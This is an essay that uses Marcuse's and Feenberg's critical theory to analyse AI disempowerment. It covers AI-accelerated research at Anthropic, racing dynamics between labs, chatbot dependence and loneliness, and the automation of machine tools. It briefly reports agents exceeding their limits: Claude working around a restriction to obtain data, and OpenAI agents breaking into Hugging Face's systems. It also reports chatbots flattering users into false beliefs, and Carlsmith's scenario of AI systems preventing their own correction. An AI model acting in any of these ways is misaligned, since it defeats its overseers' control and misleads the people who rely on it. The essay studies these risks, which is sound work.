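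Agents like these matter more if they speed up the development of AI itself. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

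| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| How fast are Anthropic's models improving on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025? | About twice as fast, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
| How fast are scores rising on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks? | 1.9 times as fast as before; the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| What if the analysis includes other developers' models? | 1.4 times |
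| How much of the current acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80% |

If AI accounts for four-fifths of a doubling in the pace of research, Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before if it didn't use AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to a further speed-up over the next year. But people still run the research, and METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

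Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while the private version of the same document said the speed-up was plausibly already more than twofold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

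In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. By the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

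The amount of code AI writes does not show how much research has accelerated. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the new code is as good as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and Google DeepMind's October figures partly support them, because AI wrote most of the code there without measurably changing the pace of research.

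Employees' judgments are more pessimistic than the published assessments. Axios reported on 24 November that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Outsiders cannot inspect those models, so the report is evidence that well-informed people are alarmed, but only indirect evidence about the models. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. That is right if the agentic account is right, because an unreleased model may still be doing the company's research.

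### Why companies that warn of the danger continue

The companies' leaders say much the same in public. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and Brinsa writes that his first concern was the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. The leading companies have also signed a joint letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Yet they keep building more capable models, and any account of how people lose control has to explain why.

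The companies have acted on their own warnings. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks and moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in one type of training after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic has since resumed most of the training it stopped. It also said that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible.

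Antitrust law is a real obstacle to a coordinated slowdown. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

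Economists would recognise a coordination problem, in which each company would rather slow down with the others than race, but would rather race than slow down alone. Some invented payoffs for one company show how this works:

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| The company continues | 3 | 2 |

If the rival slows down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which equals 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better only if *p* is greater than two-thirds. This is harder to achieve with many rivals. If the company needs all four of its rivals to slow down, and each does so independently with a probability of 90%, the chance that all four will is about 66%, just below two-thirds. Companies may therefore continue even if all of them sincerely want a slowdown.

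In this version of the problem, reliable information is enough, because a company that can verify that its rivals have slowed down will slow down too. But suppose being alone in front is worth 5 instead of 3. Continuing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every possible *p*, so the company continues whatever it expects its rivals to do. An agreement would then need penalties for continuing as well as inspections.

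The agentic account holds that the companies continue because their leaders want the lead, or trust nobody else with it. A leader who wants power will value being alone in front very highly. A public call for everyone to slow down does not refute this account, since an ambitious leader would like rivals to slow down. Anthropic's redactions do not settle the matter either, because keeping research methods secret denies them to reckless competitors and also protects the company's own advantage. The terms a company accepts when it has something to lose would be better evidence. If the leaders turned down an enforceable agreement that applied equally to everyone and left their rivals free to catch up in other ways, ambition would explain their conduct better than fear of being left behind.

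Anthropic's history is a rough test of how much motives matter. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 and said they wanted to put safety first. Five years later, it is one of the companies whose agents most clearly speed up AI development. New leaders with different intentions did not keep it out of the race, which is some evidence against the idea that a few unusually ambitious people are the problem. The evidence is limited because the founders chose to compete at the frontier, arguing that careful developers ought to be there.

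### Does impersonal domination explain more?

Anthropic's history would not have surprised Marx. In Feenberg's summary, Marx thought impersonal domination comes from market pressure and worker resistance, which no owner can ignore for long.

This explanation of why worried companies continue is nearly the same as the coordination problem. In both, well-meaning people do what they wouldn't choose if they decided together, and replacing them changes little. The economist's version is more exact because it shows how confident a company must be in its rivals before it slows down, and when a simple promise is enough.

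It is also more general, because states can be caught in a race without any market between them, as the United States and the Soviet Union were with nuclear weapons. In the interview *Technology, culture and critical theory* (Feenberg and McCarthy, 2023), Daniel McCarthy, a scholar of international relations, asked Feenberg why his work had paid less attention to competition between states. Feenberg answered mainly with Japan and the idea that different cultures could produce different kinds of modern society. That leaves a gap where AI is concerned, because the danger would remain even without a market if governments took over the AI companies and then raced one another.

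In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training and stayed in business, which fits poorly with the strict form of Marx's claim. A mill that sells the same cloth as its neighbours at a thin profit may have no freedom to pause, but a company with a distinctive product and patient investors has some. How much it has depends on finance and can't be determined from the concept of "domination".

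The table of payoffs leaves out Marx's second force, the resistance of workers, and here impersonal domination does suggest something new. AI researchers are scarce and hard to replace, and some of those at the leading companies want training to stop. Their employers therefore have a reason besides speed and cost to automate research, because a company that needs fewer researchers has less to fear from their refusal. If this reason matters, we should expect companies to automate some jobs earlier than the savings alone would justify, namely those in which employees could obstruct them. METR's published figures don't divide the acceleration among the stages of research, so they can't be used to test this prediction, but the company's internal plans could be.

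The explanations also lead to different remedies. Someone who sees only a coordination problem would legalise talks about safety, set up inspections and otherwise leave the companies as they are. Feenberg holds that companies can act differently only if their structures change, which here would mean changing who owns them or what their owners can demand. An agreement to limit AI development would help test these explanations. If companies with ordinary investors signed a verifiable limit and kept to it for years, changing their ownership would have been unnecessary. If they obeyed its exact terms but moved their spending to whatever it didn't cover, Feenberg's case would be stronger. But an economist could reach the same conclusion by adding investors to the model, and might propose heavier liability for harm instead of new ownership.

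Neither Marx's theory nor the coordination problem explains why the companies are racing to build agents that act on their own rather than something else. Feenberg's idea of underdetermination could explain that choice. In the interview, he recalls that gas and electric refrigerators once seemed about equally good and that some people preferred gas. In his view, electric refrigerators won largely because the electrical industry was more concentrated and had more political influence. Anyone who argues that AI is similar would have to show that companies had a workable alternative to such agents and identify who rejected it.

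The measures of success are a plausible place to look. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks whose answers are easy to check, and it is uncertain how performance on those tasks relates to broader ability. Training is also easiest where a computer can check the result. If a company rewards an agent for finishing a task but has no equally good measure of the damage done along the way, it should expect some recklessness. Marcuse criticised something similar as technical rationality, but AI researchers have for years described the fault without him, as a badly specified reward. The critical account would add to their work only if it could show why companies kept such measures when better ones were available, for instance because customers compare models by the same scores.

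### Whether an artefact can have a program

On the agentic account, the AI systems Carlsmith describes might serve nobody. Critical theorists have hardly addressed this difficulty. Marcuse and Feenberg wrote about machines that serve some people at the expense of others, and in the 2023 interview Feenberg comes close to ruling out machines that serve nobody.

He was discussing actor-network theory, a school of social research associated with the French sociologist Bruno Latour. Its members describe society as networks in which both people and things make a difference, and they say that things can have "programs", as people do. If a metal roof rusts, they would say that the builder's program was to keep out the rain and that the iron and oxygen followed an "anti-program". Discussing this idea with McCarthy, Feenberg grants that a gun on the floor can make things happen, but he does not agree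 that things have programs "in a meaningful sense", and he thinks it is enough to apply the idea to human beings.

He uses it to put people on an equal footing. A factory owner has a program for the factory, and so does the union leader. The law backs the owner's orders, but a researcher who wants to understand the conflict should not dismiss the union's plans as mere interference. Feenberg treats the public the same way when it disputes an expert decision.

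His decision to limit programs to humans makes sense for rust. Once the builder paints the roof, the problem is solved, because rust does not adapt to get around the paint. But an AI agent sometimes adapts. When Claude met a restriction and worked around it to get data, it changed its method and kept to its task. To predict what such a system will do next, we need to know what it is trying to achieve, whether or not it experiences trying. A theory that gives programs only to humans would have to describe the event as the company's program going wrong, or as an accident, and neither description would lead anyone to expect the agent to try again by a different route.

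Feenberg's own work offers a starting point for a repair. In *Critical Constructivism* he recognises three ways things act on people. Tools shape their users, as when someone becomes a carpenter by working with a carpenter's tools. The available technology shapes the world people live in. Technology also has unintended consequences, such as pollution, that harm those who caused them. An AI agent that defies its makers is closest to pollution, but pollution does not adapt when someone tries to contain it. A fourth kind of agency would cover artefacts that find new ways to pursue a result when people block the old ones.

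Adopting all of Latour's view would be a worse repair, because it would put AI agents and rusty roofs in the same category and lose the important difference between them. Feenberg would also have to separate two uses of the word "program". When he attributes a program to the union leader, he both describes what the union is doing and defends its right to be heard. An AI agent may have a program in the descriptive sense without any right to have people accommodate it. Whether some AI systems deserve moral consideration is a separate question, which their ability to get around a restriction does not settle.

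With this change, the critical account could describe AI companies' deliberate effort to build things with more agency, a reversal that critical theorists are well placed to notice. Feenberg argues that most modern technology and management aims to reduce the agency of both people and things, so that they do only what those in control require. AI companies want more agency because an agent that can plan is worth more than one that needs instructions at every step. A manager who replaces an independent-minded researcher with such an agent may still have a subordinate that might refuse. Economists have long studied subordinates with aims of their own, so the point is not unique to critical theory. And the change only lets Feenberg's theory describe a danger that Carlsmith had already explained, without showing that the danger comes from technical rationality.

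Critical theory needs no such amendment to address secret loyalties. If an executive trains a company's agents to serve the executive alone, the agents carry out a human program that their design hides. Feenberg's usual questions about who chose the design and whom it leaves without a say apply directly. The critical account is therefore better suited to the coups that Davidson and his co-authors describe than to Carlsmith's systems.

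Even the amended theory has a problem with timing. Feenberg expects the public to intervene mostly after the fact, because people seldom have an opinion about a technology until they have felt its effects. That can work for air pollution, which a later law can clean up. But Carlsmith argues that by the time people want to correct AI systems, the systems may be able to prevent it. Control would have to begin inside the companies, before release, and METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are an early example of what that might involve. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had also planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

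## People who rely on chatbots for judgment and company

Chatbots affect most people every day, while AI agents that do research affect them only indirectly. People ask chatbots how to answer an ex-partner's message or whether a friend has behaved badly, and they turn to them for company. Nobody forces them to do this. If these users are losing control, the economic account has trouble explaining it, because the companies that run the chatbots still depend on their subscriptions and attention. Marcuse's work should explain it better, because he wrote mainly about people who give up control willingly and for good reasons.

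### What users hand over

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors had also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they hold false beliefs about their situation, make value judgments that are not truly their own, or act against their own values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, talk them into ranking economic needs above wildlife, or misstate their position in a public comment they were too busy to write. In the last case, the person knows the facts and still cares about the forest, but the authorities receive an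 opinion the person doesn't hold.

On this definition, losing a skill is not always a loss of power. Someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars has lost nothing that matters for seeing the world accurately or acting on their values. Deferring to someone else isn't always a loss either, as when patients defer to doctors.

A transcript rarely shows a user's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, not distortion itself. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

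Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe problem, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, that would still mean 76,000 of them. The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had really happened:

| What the chatbot may distort | Example of a severe case | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
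| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms that a government plot exists | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only the chatbot's moral guidance | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 0.018% |

Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then came back to say "it wasn't me". Others had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs that Claude had encouraged, and most of them still held those beliefs afterward. The study's figures probably miss many cases, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot. But people also regret messages they write themselves, and the study has no comparison group to show how often.

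About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software. Software conversations made up about 40% of all use.

Sharma and colleagues looked for changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the most sensitive topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. New Claude models came out around that time, but the increase took several months. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or they may have had fewer plain errors to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the feedback.

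Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations where the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, and to those where they had evidently come to believe something false. They did so far less often where they had acted on the advice and showed signs of regret. Ratings were therefore a poor way to detect false beliefs, but they did reflect bad advice once users had seen the results.

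These findings come from one company's chatbot, running models that are now a year old. In its summary of the study, Anthropic says AI's influence on personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases. The low rates are consistent with that, but the company has an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

### Company and loneliness

Surveys can cover the rest of a user's life, which single conversations leave out. For a study published in November 2026, the polling company Gallup questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier than those who did not.

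Gallup's researchers warned that they could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, AI makes people lonely, or something else explains both. About 93% of young people still had at least one strong friendship in person, and in most countries young people most often rated their AI companionship as medium. Nearly half of Australians with AI friends rated the relationship highly, but only 12% in Poland did, so national culture or the products available seem to matter a good deal.

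An experiment can provide better evidence about causes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the other group, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they went back to AI. The evidence is only moderately strong, because chance would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time if giving up AI had no effect, and the participants knew the trial was about giving up AI.

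The result is interesting because few participants were looking for company, and 84.4% used AI most often for productivity. During the two weeks, some asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to the chatbot. Someone who asks ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet may see less of a colleague without having decided to, and the colleague loses the conversation too. An economist could explain this as a side effect that nobody takes into account, without any theory of domination.

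Users often feel that they are gaining control. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people who used chatbots daily and found that this feeling guided how they used the chatbots. That needn't conflict with the experiment, because a person can become more capable at work while becoming more socially isolated, and will probably notice the gain in capability sooner.

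### The driver who follows the signs

In *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology*, Marcuse (1941) tried to explain why people submit to a system when nobody is threatening them. He cited Nazi Germany as his example of how terror can use technical efficiency, but most of his argument also applies to democracies.

Marcuse began with the ideal of the individual that took shape in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Under this ideal, reasonable people worked out for themselves how to live, and criticised their society when it stood in the way. He thought the ideal suited an economy of small, independent competitors, where what people achieved was largely their own work. Then mechanised firms drove out or absorbed the small ones, and most people came to work towards goals that someone else had set. They still reasoned, but only about how best to reach those goals, and they were judged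 by their efficiency as the firm defined it.

Technical rationality is this narrower kind of reason after it has spread from the factory to offices, schools and leisure. People can no longer use it to judge the system, because the system sets its standards. Marcuse quotes the engineer Frederick Taylor, who wanted exact science to settle disputes between workers and managers. Under Taylor's scheme, a worker who objected to the pace would have to dispute a measurement rather than confront the manager who chose what to measure.

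Marcuse's simplest example is a man who drives to a distant place, following the route on a highway map. He follows signs for where to turn, where to stop for a drink and even when to admire the scenery, and someone has built a car park where the view is best. Marcuse concedes that others have done the thinking for the driver, "perhaps for the better", and that the driver gets what he wants. Anyone who ignored the signs would arrive late and look like a crank. The driver doesn't feel that a hostile power has taken his freedom, because every instruction he follows is good advice.

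Suppose a teacher called Dana must decide whether to take a job in another city. A chatbot compares salaries, rents and travel times in a minute, more thoroughly than she could in an evening, so she reasonably follows its recommendation. The following week she asks it how to settle a quarrel with her sister, for equally good reasons. After a year she takes most decisions to the chatbot first. She may no longer know what she would decide without it, even though she has made no mistake that a sensible friend would have warned her about.

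Marcuse's driver at least chose the destination, whereas Dana may leave even that to the chatbot. Drivers who dislike a new road can also object together because they all see the same signs, while nobody else sees the advice Dana receives. But she can ask the chatbot to argue the opposite case, which a driver can't do with a sign. In 1941, Marcuse still thought that technology could promote liberty as easily as authoritarian rule. A liberating chatbot might offer several perspectives, help users clarify their own values, and leave the judgment to them, as described in the rating scale used by Sharma and colleagues.

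The chatbot study best supports Marcuse where users delegated moral judgments. In conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting values, nearly all users asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and few disputed the answer. They behaved much like the driver, although the researchers found no sign that any of them had adopted judgments foreign to their values.

Critical theory of technology is a poor fit for users' false beliefs. The most common cause of these beliefs was flattery. Claude agreed with what users already suspected, and they built further suspicions on its agreement. Marcuse feared that individuals would adapt to an impersonal standard, and he did not foresee a machine that adapted to the individual. Researchers had already explained this behavior by the way companies train chatbots on human approval.

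Marcuse wrote that machines that help people to communicate also absorb feelings that people might otherwise have for one another. He thought the average man cared for hardly any living being as persistently as for his car, and that the adored machine became "something like a human being". This description fits a user in love with a chatbot better than it fits a motorist. But Marcuse offered no evidence about motorists, and Gallup's figures on friendship count against the claim that most young people have transferred their affections to machines.

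### Wanting what the system supplies

The driver chooses his own destination, so the example does not show that anything is wrong with what he wants. In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse extended the argument to people's wants. He called a need false if particular social interests impose it on people and it perpetuates toil, aggression, misery or injustice. In his view, only vital needs, such as food, clothing and housing, have an unqualified claim to satisfaction. A person may feel that a false need is entirely their own, and be happy when it is met.

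Dana's need for one particular chatbot, which remembers everything she tells it and is available at three in the morning, might be false in this sense, although her wish for company in a new city is not. There would be reason to call the need false if the chatbot's maker gained by making her depend on it and her dependence prolonged the loneliness that the chatbot relieved.

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives some support to the claim about loneliness, though mostly for people who used AI to get work done. It doesn't support the claim about the company's interests, because the participants' isolation could have happened without anyone planning it. Stronger evidence would be internal documents showing that a company had tested two versions of a companion and kept the one that users found harder to leave. Some users in the chatbot study became distressed at the thought of reaching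 their message limit, and others elsewhere have protested when a company withdrew a chatbot they loved. Such dependence alone proves little, because people also grieve over things that were good for them.

Marcuse's other major claim in the book is that one-dimensional thought has no place for ideas that go beyond the existing order. People either reject such ideas or translate them into problems that the existing order can solve. In one of his examples, from interviews at a Western Electric factory, a worker complained that piece rates were too low. The interviewers learned that his wife was in hospital and that he was worried about the bills, and they concluded that his complaint was really about his own finances. The new version was more precise, and the company could act on it, but it left out the worker's claim about everyone's wages.

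A chatbot could easily do the same. If Dana writes that the teachers at her school have far too much work, it may give her a better timetable and a polite way to refuse extra duties. These would help her, but they also turn a complaint about the school into a problem with how she manages her week. Researchers could check how often this happens by giving several chatbots the same workplace complaints and counting the replies that mention colleagues, unions or the law as well as personal coping. They could then compare the replies with those of human advisers, who may be just as one-dimensional.

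This prediction is more useful than the one about false needs because anyone can inspect what chatbots write, and a company could correct the fault without deciding what Dana ought to want. It also differs from what Sharma and colleagues measured. If a chatbot gave Dana accurate facts and respected her values, the conversation would pass their test even if neither she nor the chatbot mentioned that the school could hire another teacher.

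### Culture and satisfied preferences

Kulveit and colleagues instead approach what people want through the theory of cultural evolution. They treat beliefs, customs, stories and songs as variants that compete to spread. Some spread because they help people, as recipes and craft skills do, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. So far, all of them have needed human hosts, which has limited the harm, because a community with ruinous customs tended to fail and its customs disappeared with it.

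AI could remove that limit by replacing people as both makers and consumers of culture. Kulveit and colleagues expect demand to come partly from loneliness, since few people have access to unlimited patience and affection, and a chatbot can appear to offer both. They also expect people to use AI because others do, just as people hire lawyers to deal with courts. Societies learn slowly to recognise new kinds of manipulation, while AI systems can try new variants very quickly.

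Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these texts ended up in the training data for later models. Even models from other companies could then play the character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the character spread partly because models reproduce it so easily.

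In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture flourishes while losing influence. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures remain marginal within the states around them. In the worst outcome, harmful ideologies can survive without human followers, and culture develops too fast for people to understand it.

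Marcuse would find much of this familiar, but the idea that culture might not need people at all would be new to him, because the mass culture he criticised had to keep its audience. He can add little to Kulveit and colleagues' account of how culture works. They are more precise about how a bad idea spreads, and their claim about culture's need for human hosts explains why things might get worse than in his day.

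They do share a difficulty with him. In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues admit that culture "not only reflects human preferences but actively shapes them". Yet they define a society's alignment as the degree to which it gives people what they want. If AI changes what people want, a society can become better aligned without giving them anything more. Dana's weekly decisions show how, with some invented numbers:

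| | Decisions Dana wants to make herself | Decisions she makes herself | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| After six months | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| After two years | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If we judge by whether her preferences are satisfied, Dana had a bad period and then recovered completely. But she makes no more decisions after two years than she did after six months, so we can't tell from her satisfied preferences whether she is in control. She may have lost control, or she may have found that the chatbot is better at choosing insurance and be glad to have the time. We would need to know how her preference changed and whether she could take the decisions back.

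Philosophers have long discussed adaptive preferences, meaning wants that shrink to fit what is available, so the problem can be understood without Marcuse. But he makes it central to his theory, whereas Kulveit and colleagues put it in a footnote. This difference matters in practice because someone who takes the problem seriously will not rely on satisfaction surveys to warn of disempowerment.

Marcuse would also reject the starting point of Kulveit and colleagues, that today's economy, states and culture are fairly well aligned with what people want. He thought these institutions look responsive because they first teach people to want what they supply. Kulveit and colleagues answer in another footnote that they claim only that some mechanisms now keep institutions partly aligned with what people want, and that AI threatens those mechanisms. They do not claim that present institutions satisfy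 people completely or are ethical or just.

That is a good answer to the charge of complacency, because a bad arrangement can still become worse, but it doesn't solve the measurement problem. If AI-made culture taught people to be content with less influence, alignment as the paper defines it would improve while disempowerment increased. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that we can still ask how cultural patterns affect human welfare. Someone must then decide what welfare includes, a question that has troubled Marcuse's readers for decades.

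### Who may call a need false

In a short 1970 book on Marcuse, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre asked what gave Marcuse the right to tell other people what they truly need, and how he had escaped the indoctrination that supposedly affected everyone else. If Marcuse could think his way out, perhaps other people could too, and then society is less one-dimensional than he claimed. If nobody can, Marcuse's own book is a product of the indoctrination. MacIntyre also saw a political danger, because a minority that believes it alone can see the truth may conclude that it should re-educate the rest.

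Marcuse's answer is that individuals must decide for themselves once they are free. This at least rules out letting a committee ban companion chatbots on the grounds that their users are deluded. But his answer gives no way to tell when people are free enough, so someone defending it can dismiss every contented user as not yet free.

In *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (2004), Bruno Latour makes the broader complaint that critics switch between two arguments so that they always win. When people believe an object has power over them, the critic says they have projected that power onto it. When they believe they act freely, the critic says hidden forces drive them. Such a critic would tell a user who loves a chatbot that it is only a program, and a user who calls it a mere tool that it controls them. In both cases, the critic claims to know better and treats the user's experience only as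 a symptom.

In his 2023 interview with McCarthy, Feenberg advises taking the plans of workers and the public as seriously as those of owners and experts, which suggests a reply. A critic who follows this advice starts from objections that people already make and asks why the design does not address them, so the critic does not have to diagnose anyone.

Feenberg's approach starts from users' own objections, so it works for chatbot users who have regrets. When they write that a message sounded nothing like them, they are already criticising the product. The approach works less well for contented users, who raise no objections. It avoids paternalism by giving up on these users, the case that interested Marcuse most, and so it offers little to someone who happily believes in an imaginary conspiracy.

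David Berry's *Synthetic Media and Computational Capitalism* (2025), an attempt at a critical theory of AI, takes the opposite approach. Berry argues that the old idea of false consciousness is no longer enough once machines produce culture that people cannot tell from human work. He proposes the term "post-consciousness" for a condition in which the boundary between individual and synthetic consciousness becomes porous. The term may describe the experience of writing every message with a chatbot. But it makes MacIntyre's question harder to answer, because if we can't separate users' thoughts from the machine's, we can't ask users what they think of the arrangement.

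### Asking users who know the effects

Marcuse's requirement that people be free before their answers about their own needs count is too vague to test. A weaker requirement that we can test is that people know what their reliance on AI does to them and have some recent experience of doing without it. We can then ask whether they still endorse that reliance. This leaves the decision with the users, as Marcuse wanted, without waiting for a free society.

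Suppose researchers randomly divide 1,000 regular chatbot users into two equal groups. At the start, 400 people in each group say they are happy with how much they rely on AI. The researchers then show one group how many of their messages and decisions began with the chatbot, tell them what independent studies have found, and ask them to take a two-week break like the one in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. The other group carries on as before.

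Afterwards, 370 people (74%) in the ordinary group and 270 (54%) in the informed group still endorse their reliance. Some people would have changed their minds without the information and experience, so the effect of these is the difference between the groups, 20 percentage points. Marcuse would have been right that many satisfied users were satisfied only because of what they did not know. If the two groups gave the same answers, this would count against him. A defender could still object that the informed group was not free, but would then have to say what else freedom requires and test that too.

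The researchers should also return three months later to see who has cut down. People who wanted to cut down and managed it had delegated decisions that they could take back, which is compatible with meaningful control. If they wanted to but failed, they have lost some control, whether or not they enjoy the conversations. Some users may have nobody else to turn to. In the chatbot study, about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence came from users whose other support had collapsed. For them, a break from AI could be cruel as well as uninformative.

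Asking teachers how they feel about their colleagues' use of the chatbot would reveal effects that individuals can't correct alone. Dana may endorse her own use but wish that her colleagues still came to her for help. If most teachers say the same, their reasonable individual choices are producing a result they all dislike, and better information won't be enough to change it. The school would need a common rule, such as a weekly hour for planning lessons together.

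Such a study would also test the standard by which companies choose among possible chatbots. To test this directly, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and used a preference model, a program that predicts which answer people would prefer, to choose among them. It sometimes picked a disempowering answer when a better one was available. Claude could evidently produce both kinds, so technical limits did not determine which was chosen, which fits Feenberg's idea of underdetermination. But selecting answers this way barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. Raw thumbs-up ratings favour disempowering conversations, while the preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, was roughly neutral. This is weak support for the claim that the companies' standards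 cause the harm.

The agentic account explains little of this evidence, because the users asked for what they got and the study found no hidden plan to steer them. The account would matter much more if a company or government quietly adjusted the advice that hundreds of millions of people receive. The account's usual remedy, testing AI systems for concealed aims, could detect this but would miss flattery that users openly reward. The economic account's usual remedy, a share of the income from AI, would give Dana more money but would not make Dana better able to decide.

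According to critical theory of technology, companies should change what they measure. Sharma and colleagues give much the same advice without citing Marcuse or Feenberg. They propose that training account for long-term effects on users and that chatbots check in with users periodically. Feenberg would add that users should help choose the measure, since the company has reasons to prefer one that keeps them talking.

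A company that makes its chatbot less flattering on its own may lose customers to a more flattering rival. It could gauge this risk by asking users to rate the same advice on the day they receive it and again a month later. If users rate the less flattering chatbot higher the second time, the company can show those ratings to customers and investors. If they still prefer flattery after seeing where it led, the company will need an outside rule to protect it from its competitors. The users who prefer flattery will then have a fair claim to be heard before anyone writes that rule.

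## Machine tools, programming and who controls the work

People who use a chatbot at home can decide how much to hand over to it, but at work an employer often decides for them. Feenberg built much of his theory on factories, where managers choose the machines that workers have to use. He cites the historian David Noble's study of how American industry automated its machine tools after the Second World War as evidence that employers have used machines to take skill away from workers.

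### Two ways to automate a lathe

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal into parts. In the 1940s, a skilled machinist read the drawing of a part and operated the machine by hand. Inventors wanted the machine to follow a program on tape instead, so that a workshop could switch to a different part by changing the tape. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011), first published in 1984, describes two ways of making the program.

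With record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded its own movements on magnetic tape. The machine then played back the tape to make more copies of the part. The recording included adjustments that the machinist made without thinking, such as allowing for a worn cutter.

With numerical control, the work began in an office, where a programmer broke the job down into steps and wrote them out as numbers. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *VAULT // 1958* (1958) describes how one device punched the planning sheet onto a tape, a computer used that tape to calculate the path of the cutting tool, and a second tape carried the results to the machine. The programmer had to foresee every movement, and someone then had to try out the tape on the machine and correct the errors. Numerical control could produce shapes that no machinist could cut by hand,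 but Noble estimates that machinists could do more than 90% of metalworking without it.

Noble compares the two methods to two ways of making a player-piano roll. A technician can work from the printed score and mark a hole for every note, or a pianist can play the piece while a machine records the keys they press. Recording is quicker and requires a pianist.

Two young engineers at General Electric, Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, demonstrated record-playback at Schenectady, New York, in 1947. It was accurate to a thousandth of an inch, about as good as any copying machine then on sale. The company had just lost a strike there, in which the local union, led by former machinists, kept the plant shut for about two months in early 1946.

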